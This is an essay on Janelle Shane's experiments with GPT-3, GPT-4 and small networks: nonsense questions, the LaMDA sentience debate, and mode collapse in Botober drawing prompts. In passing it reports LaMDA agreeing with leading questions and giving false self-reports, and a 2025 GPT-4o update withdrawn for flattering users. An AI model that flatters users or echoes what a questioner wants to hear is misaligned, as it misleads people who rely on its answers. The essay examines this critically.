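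To check whether the name was the cause, Shane made a similar request about *Myophoria*, another ancient mollusk genus, and got descriptions of harmless filter feeders. This was a small but sensible control, because it kept the form and general subject the same while removing the association with sharks. A prompt can thus determine what kind of text the model writes, and even what it calls the animal, without controlling where the details come from. Shane's larger worry was that if a model's training text is full of hateful posts about a group of people, some of that may color what it writes about them in an unrelated context.

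### How many eyes does a foot have?

GPT-3 also accepted premises built into questions, as Kevin Lacker showed in July 2020 in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He used the same OpenAI prompt with which GPT-3 had correctly counted a giraffe's eyes. The model answered that a foot has two eyes, and that the sun and a blade of grass have one each. It also said that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that one can "sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle".

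Some of the wrong answers were less random. When Lacker asked who was president of the United States in years before the country existed, GPT-3 accepted the false premise and answered Queen Elizabeth I for 1600, James I for 1620 and William Penn for 1700. Lacker thought these were good guesses in a sense, because each had held power over some territory or body connected with the later United States.

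Lacker's prompt included no example of anyone rejecting a question. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied with a version that did. It introduced a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and it included two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then began rejecting nonsense questions.

Sabeti wondered whether Cammarata had been lucky, and tested the idea on 51 questions in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. With more examples in the prompt and the temperature at zero, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The one nonsense question it failed to reject was about the volume of a square. Most of the sensible questions it rejected were about things it could not have known, such as the password to Larry Page's email.

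The other errors show a weakness in the method, which is that GPT-3 was responding partly to whether a question made sense and partly to whether it resembled the examples. It rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" until Sabeti noticed that every example beginning with "how" had been nonsense, and added two sensible ones. It also refused to explain why Hawaii has so many rainbows, apparently because a nonsense example had mentioned both Hawaii and rainbows. Yet it accepted that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox.

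The zero temperature also made the rejections look firmer than they were. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, the model gave "yo" a probability of about 36% as the first word and gave the runner-up, which led to the answer "two bonks", about 18%. At a temperature of 1, it would have started with "yo" only about one time in three.

*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, used a similar prompt. Ernest Davis of New York University suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) therefore asked odd but meaningful questions and allowed a third reply, "I don't know". GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and "I don't know" when asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It answered seven of the questions, five of them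 correctly. Davis judged that it did better than chance in a very small sample, but was "certainly not reliable".

Cammarata's prompt supports the earlier objection that a bad answer may come from a bad prompt, but it could help only a user who knew in advance to expect nonsense.

### Interviews with a squirrel and a river

In June 2022, language models' tendency to play along became part of a public argument about consciousness. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had concluded that the company's conversational language model, LaMDA, was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. Google put him on administrative leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. Shane responded with *Interview with a squirrel* (2022) on AI Weirdness.

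Shane wrote a one-sentence introduction and a reporter's questions, and GPT-3 wrote the answers, which she left unedited. The first introduction described an advanced AI "who is secretly a squirrel". GPT-3 wrote that being a squirrel was exciting, with plenty of running, jumping and food. When the reporter asked whether it had hinted at its true nature, GPT-3 wrote that it had been waiting for the right time "to come out and say it".

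GPT-3 played four more interview subjects. The tyrannosaur denied all knowledge of "the alleged incident last week". The former vacuum-cleaner pilot defended sending a fleet of trucks down side streets to avoid a crack in the pavement. The character inside a Magic 8 Ball said it was comfortable there. The Chicago River first said it dated from the river's beginnings, then said a university research team had created it. When the reporter asked how both could be true, it said it was the river inside a virtual world. It also said it enjoyed the green dye on St. Patrick's Day.

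Shane's post correctly names LaMDA at the start, but then mistakenly describes Lemoine as swayed by an interview with GPT-3. Lemoine had interviewed LaMDA, while Shane's squirrel came from GPT-3, a different model built by a different company. The computer scientist Boaz Barak partly filled this gap in the comparison in a comment on *Alright, so here are my comments…* (2022), a blog post by fellow computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Barak reported putting Lemoine's questions to GPT-3 and getting similar answers.

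Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Lemoine offered LaMDA's descriptions of its inner life as evidence that it had one.
2. GPT-3 can describe the inner life of a squirrel just as fluently, and it is not a squirrel.
3. A model can therefore produce such a description without the description being true.
4. The web is full of fiction and speculation about how a conscious AI would talk, and an interviewer's leading questions tell the model to follow that script.
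5. People should therefore expect a model to call itself conscious in such an interview, whether or not it is.

In Marketplace's *Modern chatbots AI weirdness reaches new heights* (2023), Shane argued that a model that describes being a self-aware robot is not necessarily one, because "this one's describing the experience of being a squirrel."

The fourth step fits Lemoine's transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), well. LaMDA first introduces itself as a friendly and helpful "automatic language model". A few lines later, Lemoine says he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks if that is true. "Absolutely," LaMDA answers, and calls itself a person. The published interview includes no conversation starting from the opposite assumption. Aaronson commented that LaMDA would "happily report a completely different inner experience" if someone prompted it differently.

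### What Lemoine had on his side

Lemoine's document was more careful than Shane's joke might suggest. He and an unnamed collaborator wrote that they could not settle the question and wanted Google to examine it. They disclosed that they had edited nine conversations into one, sometimes changing the order, and they marked the questions they had altered. They did not change LaMDA's wording, and they gave colleagues links to the full transcripts.

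Lemoine also raised some of the obvious objections during the interview. He asked LaMDA whether he might be projecting feelings onto a program that was only choosing words to maximize some function. When he pointed out that it had told stories about things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom, LaMDA replied that it was trying to empathize. The document reports that LaMDA's personality varied between conversations, and raises the question of whether each personality would need its own verdict. That is close to Shane's point, although Lemoine drew a different conclusion.

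His other evidence was LaMDA's skill with language. It discussed injustice in *Les Misérables*, interpreted a Zen koan, and wrote a fable in which a wise owl protects the forest from a monster in human skin. Aaronson did not believe that LaMDA was sentient, but he called the transcript "mind-bogglingly impressive" and thought that an expert from 1990 might have taken it as a sign of general intelligence. Two years earlier, Branwen had written that chatting with GPT-3 "feels uncannily like chatting with a human". It is not obvious, though, how far such skill is evidence of feeling.

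LaMDA's statements about itself are weaker evidence, partly because readers can check that some were false. In one, time with friends and family brought it joy. In another, it went days without talking to anyone and started to feel lonely. A commenter on Aaronson's post doubted that any process ran inside LaMDA between conversations. If none did, it could not have spent those days waiting. These are things a person would mention, just as a squirrel would mention running and jumping.

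Shane's argument still does not prove that LaMDA lacked consciousness. An actor can play a squirrel convincingly and be conscious the whole time. In terms of probability, what matters is how much likelier the testimony is from a conscious system than from one that isn't:

odds after = odds before × P(testimony | conscious) / P(testimony | not conscious)

Suppose a leading question would get a declaration of feelings from a conscious model 99% of the time and from an unconscious one 90% of the time. The first figure is 1.1 times the second, so a reader who started with a 1% belief that LaMDA was conscious should end at about 1.1%. If both figures were 99%, the belief would stay at 1%. Shane's squirrel example narrows the gap between the figures, which makes LaMDA's testimony nearly worthless as evidence but gives no reason to lower the belief below 1%. Tim McCormack, another commenter on Aaronson's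 post, suspected that LaMDA agreed with whoever was talking to it, and added that this was compatible with sentience and only made it harder to detect.

Better evidence would have to come from something other than the model's answers. Lemoine told LaMDA that some of its billions of internal numbers might correspond to feelings, but that nobody knew how to find them.

Shane had needed an introduction and a cooperative reporter to get GPT-3 to agree so much. Chat tuning later gave models a standing role, the helpful assistant, so users no longer had to supply one. It could also strengthen the tendency McCormack suspected, which was to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

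## Eight years of October drawing prompts, 2019 to 2026

Chat tuning also made it harder for Shane to get strange ideas from a model. The change is easiest to follow in Botober, the list of machine-written drawing prompts she has published every fall since 2019. The task, writing a short phrase for each day of October, has stayed almost the same, while the models and methods have changed nearly every year.

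| Year | Model | Method | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 (345 million parameters) | Finetuning on 124 existing prompts | "Squeakchugger", "Take Control of Ostrich" |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | A story about a glitchy space-station computer | "Tiny chocolate pants", "A lowercase infinity" |
| 2021 | Five algorithms | Five themed lists | "Sluggalope" |
| 2022 | GPT-3 in all four sizes | Interviews | "A shelf stable puffin", "BALLOMPS" |
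| 2023 | GPT-4 | Requests for past lists or an older style, some at temperature 1.2 | "A cushion with a bitter past", "Aerodynamic Potato" |
| 2024 | Small networks from 2017 and 2018 | Reuse of old output | "Tart of Death", "Womp mittens" |
| 2025 | Char-rnn | Training on about 800 gelatin recipes | "1 cup mayonnaise, chopped" (from one of the recipes) |
| 2026 | Char-rnn | Training on 42,000 racehorse names | "The Autumnal Autumning" (an optional substitute, from another model) |

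### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The idea came from a reader, Kail Antonio, who asked what a neural network would suggest for Inktober, a drawing challenge with an official prompt for each day. Four years of lists gave Shane only 124 examples, such as "Thunder" and "Friend", and GPT-2 memorized them in a few seconds. She reported on AI Weirdness that, at a temperature of 1.0, GPT-2 mostly repeated words from the list or filled the screen with dots. It once wrote a series of new prompts that ended with "Please submit a lynx she runs", and nearly all of them were about monsters.

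Shane raised the temperature to 1.2 and then 1.4 to push the model away from the official words. She then had to search through long run-on lines for phrases short enough to draw and check that they weren't copies. Much of that year's strangeness came from her method, because the model's best prediction would have been something like "Thunder".

In 2020, instead of finetuning a model, Shane gave GPT-3 the opening of a short story in which two people board a station after a gamma-ray burst. The station's control system hands them a drawing pad and asks for pictures of thirty-one things. GPT-3's continuations included "Juice For Humans" and "My Mandibles". When she changed "things" to "concepts", she got "The number m" and "What it is like to be a dog".

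Some continuations were unusable because they skipped numbers or because the two people interrupted the computer to argue with it. In the AI Weirdness post that introduced the name Botober, Shane put "Shadow puppetry, performed in total darkness" in a separate list of unfairly difficult prompts. Although the model was untuned and had an odd story to continue, it also produced a list of mostly dull objects, including a rock, soil, sticks and a pile of logs, along with "Not an imitation of a pile of logs".

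In 2021, five algorithms produced two lists of prompts about animals, two about Halloween and one of landscapes, according to Neatorama's *AI Generated Art Prompts For Your October Projects* (2021). The title of that year's AI Weirdness post is a request for readers to draw the AI a sluggalope, and the blog files the post under GPT-3.

In 2022 Shane interviewed GPT-3. She told it that people had typed millions of requests into image generators, and that it could now make requests of people. She allowed herself to delete an answer and have the model generate another, but not to edit or reorder its output. When she asked DaVinci, the largest version, for animals, it produced "Goats that are also computers but also goats". She let the two middle sizes pick their own themes. Babbage's was meat, which Shane regretted, and Curie's was clockwork, with answers mostly in capital letters.

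Ada, the smallest, had more trouble. Its first Halloween list began with "aaa" and "Omlette". After Shane lowered the randomness and repeated the theme a few times, it produced "ghastly fig bisque" and "SPYDER PRIEST".

### The chat models of 2023

Shane described 2023 as one of the hardest years yet. In AI Weirdness' *Botober 2023* (2023), she complained that ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bing Chat and Bard produced generic text that barely varied from one attempt to the next. Her examples were a spooky graveyard for Halloween and a beach sunset for a landscape.

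When Shane asked GPT-4 for drawing prompts without specifying a style, it tended to write alliterative lists in alphabetical order, as it had when she asked for novelty sock patterns. If she told it to stop, it replied that it would, but the alliteration got worse. Asking for the style of an early AI Weirdness post helped somewhat, though the results didn't resemble the early networks' actual output. About half of the 31 prompts she picked as the most interesting are still alliterative, including "Plaid Planet", "Taffy Tides" and "Thimble-sized Thunderstorm".

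She had more success using GPT-4's tendency to make things up. When she asked it to list the Botober prompts from earlier years, it presented a made-up list as the one from 2019, and sometimes wrote that there had been no list in 2020. The made-up prompts included "Skeleton with TOO many bones" and "Disrespecting the ancient elder tea", which were livelier than anything it wrote when she asked for new prompts directly.

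Her favorites came from the same request at a temperature of 1.2. They include "Plague microwave", "Elder sentient rice" and "Mail cannot bleed." At this setting GPT-4's answers started out strange and then turned into gibberish, in one case "gaselocity scoct slices", so she had to run it repeatedly to collect 31 prompts of a reasonable length.

Bing Chat, which also ran on GPT-4, did reproduce a few real prompts. It usually produced "sluggalope". Once it also produced "squeakchugger" and filled out the list with items such as "A very small dragon with a very large dragon". Bard's version of the 2021 list included "A fish with legs" and "A black cat".

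Shane thought these lists showed what a model loses when it compresses the whole internet into its parameters. In her view, the models had lost both the actual prompts and their style, which they replaced with a generic average. Limited storage explains the missing prompts well, but it explains the lost style less convincingly, because GPT-4 could still write "Elder sentient rice" at a higher temperature, which makes less probable words more likely to be chosen. The model could still produce odd phrases, but it had come to assign them very low probabilities.

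### How tuning narrows the answers

A request for something to draw has thousands of acceptable answers, but chat tuning tends to concentrate the probability on a few of them. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode of a distribution, which is its most probable value. Part of the cause is that human raters prefer familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that raters tend to favor answers that are already more probable under an untuned model, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

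A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. A common form of tuning rewards answers that raters like but penalizes the model for moving far from its original probabilities. If p(y) is the original probability of an answer y, r(y) is its rating and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of the training is

π(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that all the answers are equally good, but raters give each one a bonus for familiarity equal to α log p(y). The formula then becomes

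π(y) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) / Z′

where Z′ again makes the total 1. This is the formula for sampling at a low temperature, with 1/T equal to 1 + α/β. The difference is that training has built the low temperature into the model.

An untuned model might suggest a graveyard with a probability of 0.5, a haunted house with 0.3, a black cat with 0.15 and a plague microwave with 0.05. If α/β is 2, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become about 0.80, 0.17, 0.02 and 0.0008. The microwave drops from one answer in 20 to about one in 1,240, even though the raters objected to it only because it was unfamiliar.

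In this simplified case, sampling at a temperature of 3 would restore the original odds exactly. For real models, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites Verine and colleagues (2025) for the finding that temperature cannot recover the variety lost in training. This is probably because the sampler applies the temperature to each small piece of text rather than to whole ideas, so raising it makes garbled words more likely as well as unusual subjects. Shane saw both effects at a temperature of 1.2, which produced "Plague microwave" and "gaselocity".

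The paper's review of earlier work supports much of what she saw. West and Potts (2025) found that untuned models produce more varied text, and Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models of different sizes and from many families give very similar answers. Training on human ratings can reduce variety among repeated answers to one request and among answers to different requests. Shane saw the first effect in the repeated graveyards and the second in the alliteration, which appeared for socks as well as for drawings.

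Yun and colleagues (2025), also cited there, link a loss of variety to chat templates, the hidden markers that separate a user's words from the model's. A conversational format alone apparently doesn't cause it, since the original DaVinci wrote about computer goats in the middle of an interview.

However, tuning does not always narrow a model's range. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models were more varied than the text they were supposed to match. Further finetuning on examples brought models closer to the target variety, whether they had started with too much or too little. Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that models tuned on preferences kept more variety than others when only high-quality output was counted. That measure may suit most users, but it would presumably exclude "Mail cannot bleed."

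Users can also get some variety back without retraining the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program then draws one at random. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but asking for a list with probabilities makes it write down some of the others. Shane's request for invented past lists was a rougher way of steering GPT-4 away from its usual answer.

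*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) accepts that such methods help partly, but argues for changing the training itself. Its method, MoDA, adds to the prompt a control marker that selects one of several modes of answering. Training rewards the model for making the modes differ, provided the answers are good enough. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys other approaches, including one that keeps rare but good answers in the training data and another that explicitly rewards novelty and surprise.

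### Back to tiny networks

Shane's solution was to stop using large models. She had told Scientific American, in *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, that she dearly loved the half-garbled text of her early networks and that it was "almost a shame" newer programs wrote so coherently. For AI Weirdness (2024), she made that year's Botober prompts from names her laptop had generated in 2017 and 2018. They included the nail polish "Evil Gold", the *Dungeons & Dragons* spell "Tart of Death", the knitting pattern "Womp mittens" and the apple "Hellbrawk".

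In 2025 Shane trained a network again, this time on about 800 vintage gelatin recipes that readers had sent her in 2020. She used a version of char-rnn that her friend Dylan Hudson had updated for modern software. AI Weirdness' *Botober 2025* (2025) includes the network's "One Banana Salad", which contains no bananas but calls for "2 small chow cooked cream cheese" and "1 cup drained rind-chopped cream cheese". Shane found these recipes even harder to follow than GPT-2's, and used her favorite ingredients and instructions as drawing prompts.

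She also returned to the roughly 4,500 Halloween costumes that readers had sent her in 2017. A newer laptop let her run a bigger version of char-rnn, though she wrote on AI Weirdness (2025) that she couldn't tell whether the size helped. The new costumes included "Burderous bread cat", "Silence Minister" and "Mid wonka". Because the network was trained only on her list, she could look up where a phrase came from. None of the 2017 submissions used "mid" as an adjective, so that joke was an accident. She couldn't have done this check with GPT-2, which was also trained on millions of web pages.

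The same isolation limits what the network can write about. The costume list did not include *KPop Demon Hunters*, a popular 2025 film. When Shane typed "Kpop" and the first letters of "Demon", char-rnn produced "Kpop Dead of Turtles" and "Kpop Devil Monster". When she typed only "Kpop", it produced "Kpop Bader Ginsburg".

For 2026, Shane first tried Gemma 3, a family of Google models that people can download and run themselves. In *Giddy up, it's Botober 2026*, she wrote that she had hoped it would be as interesting as the early versions of GPT-3, but gave up when it suggested "The Autumnal Autumning" twice in one list (Shane, 2026). She went back to char-rnn and trained it on 42,000 registered racehorse names from the Jockey Club. She had used the same names in 2019, when she noted that the club had released them to help owners find suitable names for their horses (AI Weirdness, 2019).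 A tag on the 2026 post lets readers draw the autumnal autumning in place of anything they don't feel like drawing.

### Size or tuning?

Shane's favorite Botober is the one from 2022, when, as she put it, the GPTs were "small enough to be absolutely bonkers". Size is probably not the main reason they were so strange. The original DaVinci has 175 billion parameters and the largest Gemma 3 has 27 billion, so greater size cannot explain why Gemma 3 was duller. Gemma 3 is also newer and differs in many other ways.

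The 2022 interview is better evidence about tuning because Shane used two models from the top of OpenAI's range to continue the same conversation. She began with text-davinci-002, a newer version of DaVinci that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. It handled the conversation well, but she explained on AI Weirdness that its list of animals was "just too bland", so she switched to the original DaVinci at that point.

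Shane chose the original DaVinci again for an advent calendar later that year. She had it continue a story set in the year 20022, in which robots keep up a tradition started by a glitchy robot Santa and a motorized Christmas tree. Behind the doors it put "Blue reindeer (they're bouncing)", "Gecko Poinsettias" and "Undy, Undy, Underscore." Shane wrote on AI Weirdness that the newer versions of GPT-3 were worse at weird text because they made it look too much like text they had seen before.

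These two cases suggest that a very large model can remain strange if nobody tunes it to be helpful. But the newer DaVinci was also trained on later text and more computer code, so tuning may not be the only cause of the difference. Shane did not publish the newer model's bland list, so readers have to rely on her description of it.

Shane came closest to isolating the effect of model size outside Botober, in *AI-generated Valentine's Cards*. She gave each of the four sizes of GPT-3 the same ten descriptions of real cards to continue. The results included "I crush you the heart cake way!", to go with a picture of a cow holding a cronut. Shane wasn't sure that Ada did any worse than DaVinci, although DaVinci is far larger.

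The Botober interviews don't isolate the effect of model size, because Ada had a different theme, different questions and a lower randomness setting than DaVinci. They do suggest that size affects spelling, since Ada wrote "Inversepickleds" and Curie wrote "FLYING SMRNGGRY". Size may also affect variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models often produce less varied output than smaller ones.

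Shane chose the cards by hand, as she did with every Botober list, and this could hide a difference between the models. She kept about one in ten of the advent calendar's descriptions, so 24 doors would have taken roughly 240 attempts. A model with one usable description in three would have needed only 72, and the finished calendar might have looked just as strange. Her reasons for rejecting output also changed. In 2022 she discarded doors that were too strange to illustrate or that nearly repeated earlier ones, while in 2023 she was trying to avoid predictable answers. She suspected that some of GPT-4's prompts sounded machine-written to her only because she had read so many of them.

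Her remarks about the work are therefore more informative than the lists. Each list contains about 31 phrases she liked, whatever the model, but she resorted to asking for existing lists only with the chat models, and she gave up with Gemma 3. Comparing the first 31 answers from each model, with the same opening and temperature and nothing removed, would be fairer, though those answers would probably be worse drawing prompts.
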